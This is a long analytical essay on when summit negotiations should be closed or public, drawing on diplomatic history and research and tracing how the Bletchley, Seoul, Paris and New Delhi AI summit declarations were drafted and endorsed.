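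Reassurance is harder, because an enemy has good reason to suspect a friendly message that carries no risk for its sender. Yarhi-Milo's *Tying Hands Behind Closed Doors* examines when an enemy will believe one. Much depends on how badly the message would embarrass its sender if it came out. In July 1971 Kissinger privately told the Chinese premier that the United States would not support independence for Taiwan. A leak would have infuriated many of Nixon's supporters, so the promise gave Beijing a way to hurt him. A private promise that the speaker's allies would welcome carries no such risk and deserves less trust.

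In Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010), a threatened government may also change its view of the sender and start working against it on other issues. A government that cares little about the issue in dispute has good reason to avoid that risk, so a threat is evidence that the sender cares, whether it is made in public or in private. Reputation also gives governments reason to believe each other. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* cites Anne Sartori's argument that states avoid bluffing because they need to be believed in later disputes. Sherpas who will meet again at the next AI summit have a similar incentive, though high turnover in some governments weakens it.

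### Evidence from the Berlin crisis

These theories are hard to test because researchers usually cannot see private messages. Gill and Spirling complain that researchers do not even know which topics governments discuss in private and which in public. Declassified archives partly solve this problem.

In *The Credibility of Public and Private Signals*, Katagiri and Min (2018) used more than 18,000 documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963 to study which Soviet signals made the White House think that Moscow was willing to use force. The Soviet Union was trying to push the Western powers out of West Berlin, which lay deep inside East Germany. The crisis included two Soviet ultimatums, the building of the Berlin Wall and a standoff between American and Soviet tanks.

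According to the study's April 2018 manuscript, the researchers photographed 3,977 State Department cables, mostly from Bonn, Moscow and Berlin, to collect private Soviet statements. For public statements, they used 10,715 official Soviet broadcasts and press releases that an American agency had translated. They used another 3,726 White House papers to see how the Americans interpreted Soviet behavior. They cut the texts into 300-word pieces, classified about 1,900 by hand for signs of Soviet willingness to fight, and trained a statistical model to classify the rest. They also found 91 hostile actions in newspaper reports, mostly Soviet or East German forces stopping military convoys. Then they checked how the weekly number of White House papers expressing worry changed with each kind of signal.

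The table gives the manuscript's estimates for statements by senior Soviet officials. Each figure is the long-run change in the number of White House papers expressing worry after one more signal of that kind.

| Signal | Without control variables | With control variables |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile action | +14.9% | +11.6% |
| Private statement | +8.4% | +5.4% |
| Public statement | +1.8% | +2.8% |

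The control variables cover American elections, other disputes between the two powers and the change of president. In both versions, the effect of public statements was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Katagiri and Min attribute this result to noise in the public statements. Soviet officials spoke constantly in public, to several audiences at once, and their public threats varied more in strength than their private ones. Private messages were rarer and had a single intended reader.

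The margins of error for the three kinds of signal overlap, so the ranking is suggestive. The finding that private statements had any effect is firmer, and it contradicts the view that they are only cheap talk. The study measures how much concern the White House expressed in writing, which may differ from what Kennedy or Eisenhower believed. It also covers threats between two enemies, and offers between partners at a summit could work differently, although noise should be at least as much of a problem in a week when dozens of ministers give speeches.

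In a summary of the work for general readers, Min concludes that talks begun at a higher rank are less likely to be truly private and that their participants will posture more. Min therefore recommends that lower-level officials work out the issues behind closed doors first. At a summit, then, closing the sherpas' meetings probably matters more than closing the leaders' session, where everyone has an entourage and a prepared text.

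### What people do when they know there is a record

The US Federal Reserve provided an unusually clear test of how openness affects discussion. Its Federal Open Market Committee, which sets interest rates, had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed that nobody kept the recordings. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, they learned that transcripts of past meetings existed. The Fed soon agreed to publish transcripts after a delay of about five years. Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected no published record with what they said once they knew transcripts would be published.

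Ellen Meade had earlier found formal dissent in about 7.5% of votes from 1989 to 1997, but disagreement over interest rates in roughly 30% of contributions to the discussion. *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) coded whether each speaker in those meetings agreed with the interest rate proposed by the chairman, Alan Greenspan. After 1993, members became less willing to voice disagreement.

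Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, studied the transcripts of all 149 meetings under Greenspan, using software to sort the members' remarks into 40 topics. To separate the effect of publicity from other changes in the 1990s, they compared new members, who still had reputations to make, with experienced ones. Once newcomers knew that outsiders would read the transcripts, they came better prepared, covering more topics and citing more figures when the committee discussed the state of the economy. When it discussed the policy decision, they spoke up less and kept closer to Greenspan's topics. The researchers also estimated that newcomers gained influence over what others went on to discuss, which suggests that the gain in preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

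The central bankers became more agreeable when watched, which looks like the opposite of the posturing in Stasavage's model, where watched negotiators become less agreeable. Both groups are trying to please whoever will judge them. A junior central banker who picks a fight with a famous chairman risks looking foolish, but fighting with foreigners makes a trade negotiator look loyal. At an AI summit, a panel of scientists reviewing test results is more like the Fed, and a transcript would probably improve their preparation. Sherpas arguing over a paragraph are more like the negotiators. Neither Fed study involved an audience in the room, and people changed what they said even though the transcripts stayed private for five years.

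Daniel Naurin's *Deliberation Behind Closed Doors* (2007) compared confidential and public letters from business lobbyists in Sweden and the European Union, and found that the confidential letters appealed to the public interest at least as much as the public ones. This is evidence against the idea that openness makes people argue from the public interest because they don't want to sound greedy in front of an audience. One likely reason for the result is that officials are no more moved by a company's profits in private than in public, so a lobbyist needs a better argument in either case. A public letter also has to show the lobbyist's paying members that someone is fighting for them. Naurin's evidence covers only the arguments, though, and a lobbyist who appeals to the public interest can still obtain an unjustified favour.

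### When closing a session is justified

Closing a session is justified if participants need to make a concession, admit a problem or test an idea, and would suffer if outsiders saw that step on its own. Drafting the Declaration usually qualifies, as does a talk in which governments describe AI incidents they have not yet fixed. Closing a series of prepared speeches is not justified, because it keeps information from the public without making anyone more candid. A scientific briefing will often be better in public, because presenters will prepare more carefully and someone outside may spot a mistake.

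A closed talk should also produce a result that outsiders can judge, with the exact wording and the reasons published before governments act on it. Otherwise the public has to rely entirely on the loyalty of the people in the room. Even then, the participants' interests need scrutiny, because a minister who wants investment and a chief executive who wants light regulation may agree quickly in private at the expense of people who are absent. A host can reduce this danger by admitting a few people with different interests, such as a regulator, an opposition legislator or a consumer group, on the same terms of confidentiality. They should be free to criticise the outcome afterwards, even if they can't repeat the discussion.

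The New Delhi roundtable with chief executives passes only part of this test. Companies had a fair reason to discuss unannounced investments in private, but they also discussed regulation, which the official account left out. The host could have held separate sessions on investment and regulation, closing the first and opening the second.

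## How earlier summits divided public and private work

Declassified papers and participants' memoirs let outsiders compare what leaders did in some famous private talks with what they told the public at the time. Six of the cases below come from diplomacy and one from science. The cases differ in what participants showed the public and in whether people outside the talks accepted the result.

### Paris, 1919

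US President Woodrow Wilson set the standard that critics of closed summits still use. The first of his Fourteen Points of January 1918 called for "Open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" (Baldwin Project, *President Wilson's Peace Terms*). He was attacking the secret treaties between European powers that many people blamed for the war. In the same speech, he promised that the peace talks would permit "no secret understandings of any kind" (*Fourteen Points*, 1918). Two months later he privately told his secretary of state that he had meant to rule out secret agreements, not private discussion of delicate matters, though few readers would have taken "openly arrived at" that way.

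The peace conference opened in Paris in January 1919. A council of ten, two men from each of the five main powers, met in private to settle the agenda and hear claims. From late March, Wilson and the leaders of Britain, France and Italy did most of the bargaining among themselves, calling in outsiders when needed. Herbert Hoover, who ran American relief in Europe, attended many of these sessions because his organisation had the only telegraph system linking the countries concerned. The Nation's *January 18, 1919* recalls that Oswald Garrison Villard, the magazine's editor at the time, headed his first dispatch "Secrecy at Versailles" and predicted that the meeting would come to no good.

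The public saw the plenary sessions, where delegates mostly presented finished work. On 14 February, for example, Wilson (1919) read out the draft covenant of the League of Nations in his *Address at the Third Plenary Session of the Peace Conference in Paris*, presenting it as the unanimous report of representatives of 14 nations. The defeated countries had no voice in the deliberations. The U.S. State Department did not publish the official American minutes until the 1940s, in the series that opened with *Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States* (1942).

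Germany signed the treaty in June 1919, but the US Senate twice refused to approve it, the second time falling seven votes short of the required two-thirds. The senators had the full text, and many objected to its contents, especially the duty to defend other members of the League. Wilson had taken no senator with him to Paris, although his opponents controlled the Senate, and he later told his own party to vote against a version with reservations. The private talks hurt him mainly because the senators whose votes he needed had not taken part in them.

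The League's own council continued to meet in private. The Harvard Crimson's *Lost Open Covenants Openly Arrived At* (1920) complained that the council had sent Wilson's principle to the "junk-heap". Yet the covenant required members to register their treaties with the League for publication, and the United Nations Charter has a similar rule. Governments thus accepted Wilson's call to make treaties public but not his call to negotiate them openly.

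### Cuba, 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments kept part of their agreement secret, as well as the talks. John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev never met during the crisis and bargained by letter and through envoys. On the evening of 27 October, Kennedy sent Khrushchev a formal letter offering to pledge not to invade Cuba if the Soviet Union removed its nuclear missiles from the island. Around the same time, his brother Robert, the attorney general, met alone with the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. He told Dobrynin that the United States would also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, but needed four or five months to do so.

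According to Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, Robert Kennedy wanted secrecy because the American missiles were in Turkey under a NATO decision, and a sudden announcement that Washington was withdrawing them "would seriously tear apart NATO". The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, has reprinted the cable in translation. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, later wrote that any Soviet mention of the assurance would have cancelled it. When Khrushchev tried to confirm the arrangement in a letter, Robert Kennedy handed it back, saying such a document could irreparably harm his career, according to the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022).

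Khrushchev announced on the radio that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba, and the American pledge not to invade was also public. Kennedy told his predecessor, Dwight Eisenhower, and two other former presidents that he had turned down a trade involving the American missiles in Turkey. He also secretly edited a magazine article that accused Adlai Stevenson, his ambassador to the UN, of having "wanted a Munich". Stevenson had suggested the kind of trade that Kennedy went on to make.

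The United States kept its secret promise to remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey, though a little late. *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Nuti, 2023) shows from declassified papers that the last one came down on 24 April 1963, almost six months after Robert Kennedy and Dobrynin discussed them. Washington also removed the Jupiters in Italy, which the two men had not discussed, because removing only the Turkish ones would have attracted attention. The Pentagon lawyer who ran the operation had orders not to ask why. Washington described the change as modernisation, sent submarines to replace the missiles and reversed planned cuts in military aid to Turkey.

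The cover story was less convincing to the allies it was meant to reassure. Burr and Nuti cite Henry Kissinger's report that almost everyone in the Italian leadership believed there had been a deal, and a former Turkish president said so in parliament in 1970. The first authoritative admission in the United States came in 1989, when Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's speechwriter, confessed that he had cut the deal out of Robert Kennedy's memoir before publication. For 26 years, Americans who studied the crisis for lessons in handling an adversary relied on a false account in which Kennedy stood firm and Khrushchev "blinked".

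The secret lasted partly because the promise was simple. Soviet intelligence could see whether the missiles had gone, and the men who dismantled them did not need to know the reason. A promise to test AI models before release would be much harder to keep secret, since the testers and the companies would have to know about it.

### Camp David, 1978

Jimmy Carter invited Anwar Sadat of Egypt and Menachem Begin of Israel to Camp David because he thought they would get on better away from reporters and their own politicians. He planned for three days, or a week if the talks went well, according to the memoir excerpted in TIME's *Keeping Faith* (1982), but the talks lasted thirteen. Nearly 400 correspondents waited six miles away and depended on one man, Carter's press secretary Jody Powell, for news, according to the White House Historical Association's *The Carters at Camp David*. The organisers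 let the press in for one evening, to watch a military drill.

Powell said very little at Camp David. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency's *At Camp David Progress in Some Areas but Substantial Differences Remain* quotes a statement, approved by all three leaders, that there had been progress on some issues but large differences remained on others. The Israeli spokesman was pleased with the news blackout. If the angry column in the agency's *Behind the Headlines in Search of Sensationalism* is right, reporters filled the gap with invented stories, including walkouts and secret meetings. Powell had to spend part of his briefings denying stories.

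Begin and Sadat shouted at each other so much that Carter had to separate them after the second day, the writer Lawrence Wright says in an interview for Spokane Public Radio's *13 Days of High Emotion That Led to the Egypt-Israel Peace* (2014). Carter wrote in his memoir that the two never spoke during the last ten days, though Carter's own diary records that Begin called on Sadat on the final afternoon. Carter and his aides carried drafts from cabin to cabin. The closed setting helped because each leader could react to wording without the other, or the newspapers, treating his reaction as a final position.

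On the night of 17 September the leaders signed two framework agreements on television. One set out the terms of a peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, and the other dealt with Palestinian self-government in the West Bank and Gaza. They also exchanged letters on points they had not settled, such as Jerusalem, and published the letters five days later, as the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* records. The Egyptian foreign minister and an Israeli minister resigned in protest. Begin had insisted that the Israeli parliament decide whether to remove the settlements in Sinai, and it approved the agreements by 84 votes to 19. Egypt and Israel signed their treaty in March 1979 and are still at peace. The talks on Palestinian self-government gradually ended without an agreement.

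The worst quarrel afterwards was over a point that was not in the published texts. Carter believed that Begin had promised, late on 16 September, to build no new settlements in the West Bank for the five years of the planned transition. Begin said he had agreed to three months, according to JTA's *Carter Praises Begin on Knesset Vote but Warns Israel on West Bank*. According to a report kept by the U.S. State Department, an American diplomat told Begin that Sadat had signed because Carter was sure of the promise, so Carter's credibility was at stake.

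The surviving records do not settle the matter. Nobody took minutes of the three leaders' joint talks, according to the Israel State Archives' *Camp David*, and the U.S. State Department found no American memoranda for many of Carter's meetings. An Israeli transcript of the disputed conversation survives, and the Center for Israel Education, which published it, says that Begin mentions no freeze longer than three months. In the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in Israel to the Department of State*, Moshe Dayan, the Israeli foreign minister, recalled whispering and side conversations in the room. An editors' note to *Note Prepared by President Carter* quotes the conclusion of William Quandt, who was on Carter's staff, that what happened there "will never be known".

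### Reykjavik, 1986

Ronald Reagan disliked summits at which officials had negotiated the communiqué in advance, and his meeting with Mikhail Gorbachev in Iceland had no such communiqué. In *What Really Happened at Reykjavik*, George Shultz, then secretary of state, explains that he barred the American delegation from talking to the press and threatened to expel anyone who did, because he expected officials to leak in order to put outside pressure on the talks. The Soviet side agreed to the same embargo. Reporters responded by making an empty fish tin labelled "Iceland Waters Blackout", which listed the substance of the talks as its ingredients.

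Over two days the leaders came close to unexpected deals, including a 50% cut in long-range nuclear weapons, and discussed abolishing nuclear weapons altogether. The talks collapsed over Reagan's planned missile defence system, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Gorbachev wanted to confine to the laboratory for ten years. Even in private, late on the second day, both sides were trying less to reach an agreement than to secure a good public position if the talks failed, according to American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination*.

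The Los Angeles Times' *As Talks Adjourn, Mood Turns Cool as Icelandic Night* reported that evening that the leaders' faces showed how the talks had gone when they came out. Shultz looked exhausted as he gave reporters a full account of what the two sides had nearly agreed, and the reporters remembered his appearance better than his words. Gorbachev held his own press conference and warned of a new arms race. Within days the White House was offering senior officials to American editors and foreign television stations to explain that the meeting had been a success.

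Shultz claims that nothing leaked from Reykjavik, but according to a UPI report from that week, in the Reagan Library's *Reading File for Regan/Iceland Summit*, the news blackout did not hold. Shultz also thought the public never got over the first impression of failure, but polls in the same file were more favorable. On 13 October, the day after the talks ended, 48% of those polled called the meeting a success and 44% a failure. A day later the figures were 53% and 38%, though with only 500 people in the sample, the change could be due to chance.

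Savranskaya and Blanton compare the two governments' secret transcripts in *The Reykjavik File* (2006) and find them remarkably similar, so the rival public accounts did not come from different memories of the talks. They also find that Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's terms for missile defence research by 30 October. By then a scandal over arms sales to Iran was about to break in Washington, and American officials were retreating from what Reagan had said. The directive Reagan signed on 3 November left out his offer to abolish all nuclear weapons. Even the smaller idea of giving up ballistic missiles alarmed his military chiefs.

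In December 1987 the two countries signed the INF Treaty, which abolished their intermediate-range land-based missiles. The treaty ended in August 2019 after the United States withdrew, according to the National Security Archive's *INF Treaty, 1987-2019* (2019). Shultz thought that Reykjavik had made it possible, because Gorbachev could not take back concessions once the Americans had seen how far he would go. That is plausible, but the two sides had been negotiating over these missiles for years before Reykjavik, and War on the Rocks gives much of the credit to Reagan's ambition, Gorbachev's own wish for disarmament and the skill of the American negotiator Paul Nitze.

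### Copenhagen 2009 and Paris 2015

The United Nations climate conference in Copenhagen had far more participants than any of these meetings. Its Danish hosts worried that nearly 200 governments would never agree on a text, so they prepared their own draft and showed it to a selected group. The Guardian published the draft on the second day, and developing countries concluded that rich countries were writing the real agreement elsewhere. The formal talks made little progress for the rest of the conference. A draft of the Paris AI summit's statement also leaked in 2025.

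On the last day of the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference, Barack Obama privately settled the main points of a deal with the leaders of China, India, Brazil and South Africa. He announced it to reporters and flew home before most delegations had seen the text. Several governments, including Bolivia, Venezuela and Tuvalu, objected through the night. The conference needed consensus, so it could only "take note" of the document, known as the Copenhagen Accord. Although the press called it a failure, the next year's conference formally adopted most of its contents, including the goal of keeping warming below 2°C and a promise of $100 billion a year for poorer countries by 2020. Rich countries reached that sum in 2022.

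French officials studied Copenhagen before they hosted the 2015 conference in Paris. They invited heads of government for the opening day so that negotiators would not wait for leaders to settle the text at the end. Laurent Fabius, the foreign minister, promised that there would be no surprise draft. Ministers from different countries led closed consultations on the hardest disputes and reported to a committee of all governments, whose meetings outsiders could watch on screens. All delegations received each new draft at the same time.

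The conference adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December, and almost every government joined. Some of the decisive work still happened in private. In the last hours, American lawyers noticed that the text said rich countries "shall" set emissions targets for their whole economies, a legal duty that might have needed Senate approval. After hurried private talks, an official read out the change to "should" in a list of corrections. The agreement has remained in force through two American withdrawals, though governments' policies fall short of its goals.

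The Copenhagen and Paris climate summits come closest to a controlled comparison among the cases, because the same institution dealt with the same problem six years apart. But conditions other than the handling of the talks had also changed. By 2015 the United States and China had announced their climate targets together, most governments had already published their own, and the agreement let each country choose the size of its target, so French diplomats had less to resolve at the summit than the Danes did.

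### Asilomar, 1975

In 1974 a group of molecular biologists asked colleagues to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they understood the risks. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether and how to resume the experiments. The organisers admitted 16 journalists on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

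Scientists could therefore change their minds in front of reporters without it appearing in the news the next day, and the reporters heard the whole argument before writing their stories. The participants agreed that most of the work could restart, with stricter containment for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these ideas into formal guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as the feared accidents did not happen.

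The journalists' presence did not satisfy everyone. The organisers had left biological weapons and the ethics of genetic engineering off the agenda, and nearly everyone who voted was a scientist. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held heated public hearings about a planned Harvard laboratory and got the riskier work paused. It then asked a panel of ordinary residents to study the question, and the panel recommended letting the research continue with a few extra precautions.

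### The cases side by side

| Case | Closed | Shown at the time | Agreed | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris 1919 | Bargaining among the main leaders | Plenary sessions, full treaty | Peace treaty, League of Nations | Senate refused; settlement collapsed in the 1930s |
| Cuba 1962 | The talks and half of the deal | Soviet withdrawal, pledge not to invade | Missiles out of Cuba and Turkey | Yes; secret admitted in 1989 |
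| Camp David 1978 | Thirteen days of talks | One spokesman, then the full texts | Two frameworks for peace | Treaty with Egypt yes, Palestinian part no |
| Reykjavik 1986 | Two days of talks | Rival accounts straight afterwards | Nothing signed | Led towards a treaty that lasted until 2019 |
| Copenhagen 2009 | Host's draft, last-day deal | Leaked draft, Obama's announcement | Accord that the conference only noted | Most of the contents survived |
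| Paris 2015 | Consultations on hard points | Successive drafts, reports to all governments | Paris Agreement | Yes, with two American withdrawals |
| Asilomar 1975 | Nothing to the reporters present, but no news until the end | Full press reports afterwards | Rules for resuming research | Adopted in 1976, later relaxed |

### Why the table proves less than it seems to

Six of the seven meetings contributed to something that lasted for years, but this may overstate how often closed talks succeed, because people choose which meetings to remember. Suppose that 100 closed summits take place and 30 produce a lasting agreement. If historians write about 24 of those successes and only 14 of the 70 failures, then 24 of the 38 summits they cover, or 63%, will be successes, more than twice the true rate.

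Historians remember some failures, especially those that came before disasters. David Reynolds's *Summits* (2007) covers six meetings, including Munich in 1938, where Hitler obtained part of Czechoslovakia, and Vienna in 1961, where Kennedy and Khrushchev had a bad-tempered encounter. Dull closed meetings that achieve nothing are forgotten, and a host should worry more about holding one of those than about another Munich.

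There is also an opposite bias, because governments tend to close the talks that they expect to be difficult. Samuel Lewis, then the American ambassador in Israel, recalled in an oral history published by the Association for Diplomatic Studies and Training that Begin and Sadat accepted Carter's invitation because their direct negotiations had ended. Suppose that governments settle 80% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones in open talks, and that closing the talks raises each rate by 10 percentage points. If they close the talks for 90 of 100 hard disputes and 10 of 100 easy ones, 36 of the 100 closed talks will succeed, compared with 74 of the 100 open ones. Closure would look harmful even though it improved the chance of success for both kinds of dispute. No one knows how large either bias is, so the raw success rate of closed summits is almost no evidence of whether closing them was a good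 idea.

In July 2000 Bill Clinton brought the Israeli and Palestinian leaders to Camp David and kept the press away, as Carter had done in 1978, but the talks ended after two weeks without an agreement. In 1978 Sadat could get back all of Sinai, and Begin could get peace with Israel's strongest neighbour. The leaders in 2000 had nothing comparable to exchange, and meeting privately in the same place could not make up for that.

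Most of the cases were also one-off meetings between leaders who had the power to carry out what they agreed. G. R. Berridge's textbook *Diplomacy* treats summits held in a regular series as a separate type, better suited to patient negotiation. The AI summits are closer to that type, so the climate conferences are a better guide to them than Reykjavik.

### What a host can still learn

Lessons are more reliable when documents show why people acted, so that nobody has to infer the cause from the outcome. The documents support the distinction between closing talks and hiding their result well. The Kennedys did both, and they left a record of their reasons and of what they did to keep the secret, including deceiving allies and smearing a colleague. Carter closed the talks but published the agreements and the letters that recorded the disagreements. His one lasting embarrassment came from a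 promise that was never included in those papers. The oral promise about the Jupiter missiles held because both governments understood it the same way and could see it carried out, whereas Carter and Begin had neither a shared understanding nor agreed minutes to consult.

The documents also show participants running into trouble with people whose consent they needed: Wilson with the Senate, Obama's partners with a plenary that had not read the text, and Reagan with his own generals. These cases show that leaders in a small room overestimate how much they can deliver, though more openness would not necessarily have saved the deals, since those people might have killed them sooner. Begin's insistence on a parliamentary vote annoyed Carter, but it gave the agreement a public majority within two weeks.

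The Reykjavik and Copenhagen summits suggest that the first hour after private talks end should be planned as carefully as the talks themselves. At Reykjavik, Shultz had permission to tell the press everything and had much to tell, but no time to rest or decide what mattered most. At Copenhagen, Obama announced a deal too soon, while other people still had to approve it.

These lessons only partly fit AI, because in the diplomatic cases governments controlled the missiles, the territory or the decision to sign, whereas much of what an AI summit discusses belongs to companies. Asilomar is the closest match because its participants did the research themselves, but a government agency could enforce its rules by withholding grants. The largest AI developers do not depend on research grants, so even if a host copies Asilomar's treatment of the press, companies will need some other reason to keep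 their commitments.

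## Agreeing the declaration before and during the summit

The host writes the first draft of a declaration and sends it to the invited governments. Each government shows the draft to interested ministries and sends back their objections. Where two governments want different words, the drafters usually print both versions in square brackets until one side gives way. Most brackets disappear quickly because nobody cares enough to defend them. Those left near the end often mark red lines, which are words that a negotiator has orders never to accept or never to give up. Sherpas settle as many of these as they can and leave the rest to ministers or leaders, sometimes on the last night. Governments then tell the host whether to list them as endorsers.

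Delegations sometimes exaggerate their red lines as a bargaining tactic. A host can test one by offering a different phrase with the same meaning. A delegation that objects only to the wording will probably accept the new phrase, while one that objects to the idea won't.

Outsiders rarely see the middle of this process, but the EU's part in it is documented because the European Commission needs the member states' approval before it endorses a text for the Union. For the Paris summit, the Commission got permission to negotiate in December 2024, showed the member states drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and submitted the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence for People* (2025). The next day the Council asked each government to answer yes or no by noon on 6 February, according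 to its *Written procedure to approve the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A government could add a statement to its answer but could no longer propose new wording. The Council extended the deadline twice, and the vote closed that evening with every member state in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). Italy added that it might not join one project in the text, a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", because too few details were available. So 27 likely endorsers had agreed to the text four days before the summit opened, and a host who wanted to change anything important on the last night would probably have had to go back to all of them.

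### Bletchley, 2023

Britain announced the date and place of its summit on 24 August 2023, which gave officials ten weeks to write something that both Washington and Beijing would accept. Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that officials hoped to settle the wording by 25 October, and quoted from a draft of 16 October that Bloomberg had seen. Many of the quoted passages differ in the final version, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

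| Subject | Draft of 16 October | Published Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| How AI is designed and used | "must be" safe | "should be" safe |
| Source of catastrophic harm | "the most dangerous capabilities" | "the most significant capabilities" |
| Loss of control | AI systems "may seek to increase their own influence" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Developers' responsibility | "potentially dangerous" capabilities | "potentially harmful" systems |
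| Tests | "clear evaluation metrics" | "appropriate evaluation metrics" |

All five changes soften the language, and the published version does not contain the word "dangerous". But the governments kept the warning of "catastrophic" harm, the point on which Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had been pressing them. The governments have not disclosed who asked for which changes.

China endorsed the Declaration, although some British politicians had objected to inviting China. The text committed governments to little and twice allowed for differences in "national circumstances". On the second day, ten countries, the EU and several AI companies supported a stricter arrangement for testing new models, which did not include China.

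The UK government (2023) announced the agreement in a press release on 1 November, the first day of the summit. Reporters could then spend the rest of the summit asking what the text meant, and no delegation could delay it over a dispute on the second day. The declaration stayed open to new endorsers, and New Zealand joined almost a year later.

### Seoul, 2024

At the next summit, the ministers' statement was more demanding than the leaders' Declaration. The governments that endorsed it would work out at what point the risk from a frontier AI model becomes severe if nobody takes precautions, and which capabilities could pose such a risk. They would do this "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit.

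The word "ambition" meant that governments were not firmly committed, but the sentence still named a product and a date, which most summit texts do not. China did not endorse this statement.

### Paris, 2025

In the week before the Paris summit, the newsletter Transformer published the full 30 January draft of the declaration in *Leaked*. It noted that the draft omitted the risk thresholds that governments had promised in Seoul to work on. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft a "wasted opportunity". Herbie Bradley, a former employee of Britain's AI Safety Institute, thought that signing it would not be in the Trump administration's interests, and that Britain should consider declining if the Americans did.

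France changed almost nothing. Set beside the leaked draft, the final text in the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) differs as follows:

- The opening paragraph has "over 100" countries instead of "XX".
- A footnote to the title limits the statement to civil uses of AI.
- Another footnote names the nine founding members of the Public Interest AI Platform.
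- The last footnote links the paragraph on governance to an earlier UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society.

Otherwise the two are the same, including slips such as "though the creation of network of Observatories".

One sentence differed between versions of the declaration. In the Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), sent out on 7 February, participants work towards "a mapping of existing areas of AI governance". That probably refers to a working group of 29 states and 23 organisations and companies that met for seven months, according to *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* by its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier. In both the leaked draft and the final version, participants only "take notes" of discussions elsewhere. The EU's member states had therefore apparently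 approved a sentence that was not in the final declaration. The difference was minor, and nobody seems to have objected.

Most accounts get the number of endorsing countries slightly wrong. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reported 58, the usual figure, while Climate Action counted 61. The official list has 58 numbered entries for countries, but Estonia takes up two of them, so the correct number is 57. Another 15 entries are international bodies, campaign groups, research institutes and a company, Hugging Face.

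The United States and Britain did not sign the declaration. Washington never specified which wording it objected to. On 11 February the vice-president, JD Vance, told the other leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry, criticised European digital rules and insisted that AI stay free of ideological bias. Transformer had already singled out the draft's emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability as a likely obstacle.

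Britain objected that the text was too thin on global governance and national security. Its spokesperson said that Britain agreed with much of the rest, and denied knowing the American reasons for not signing. Britain signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity that week, so it is less likely to have objected to those subjects.

### New Delhi, 2026

India's officials settled the wording more than a week before the leaders met, although the Commission had announced only in mid-January that it intended to take part in the drafting (Council of the European Union, *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions*, 2026).

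The IT minister held the declaration back for a day to collect more endorsers. One line was already public in a European Commission press release, *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026), and dozens of governments had the full text, so the delay mainly kept it from the public. The declaration gained endorsers during the extra day, but its wording did not change.

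When the text came out, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it contained no concrete commitments. Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the text was too generic to protect the public.

The United States endorsed the New Delhi Declaration the day after Michael Kratsios rejected global governance of AI. According to ThePrint, he also condemned "bureaucratic oversight and centralised control" at a session on exports of American AI. The endorsement looked odd, but the declaration does not contain the word "governance". It also omits the United Nations, human rights, gender equality and market concentration, all of which were in the Paris statement, and includes a phrase about respecting national sovereignty. Comparing the two texts is probably the best available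 guide to what Washington could not accept in Paris, though the drafts came from different hosts and the Americans may have had other reasons.

The European Commission said that endorsing the same text reaffirmed its commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Two of the most important endorsers described their support in opposite terms, and neither contradicted the Declaration.

### The summits on military AI

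AI summits leave out military uses. A separate series, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), covers them, and its texts are not binding either.

| Summit | Text | Endorsed by | Did not endorse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China | Israel, which attended; Russia was not invited |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60 countries, including the United States | China and about 30 others that attended |
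| A Coruña, February 2026 | Twenty principles | 35 of the 85 countries attending, including Britain, France, Germany, South Korea and Ukraine | The United States and China, among others |

The Hague text was a general appeal for responsible use. The Seoul text was more specific and included the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The A Coruña principles covered human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing.

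Endorsements fell as the texts became more detailed, but the politics had also changed. The United States had a different government by 2026, and delegates in A Coruña told reporters that uncertainty about relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries reluctant to sign anything jointly.

### Do leaks kill agreement?

Drafts of at least three of the four AI summit texts reached reporters before publication. Every country represented at Bletchley endorsed the Declaration two weeks after Bloomberg quoted the draft. In New Delhi, MLex had a draft the day before release, and the number of endorsers kept growing. Paris was the only summit where important governments refused to endorse the text, and the draft there leaked so late that the EU was already approving it. France made no concessions afterwards, and outsiders could see the reasons for the refusals in the draft.

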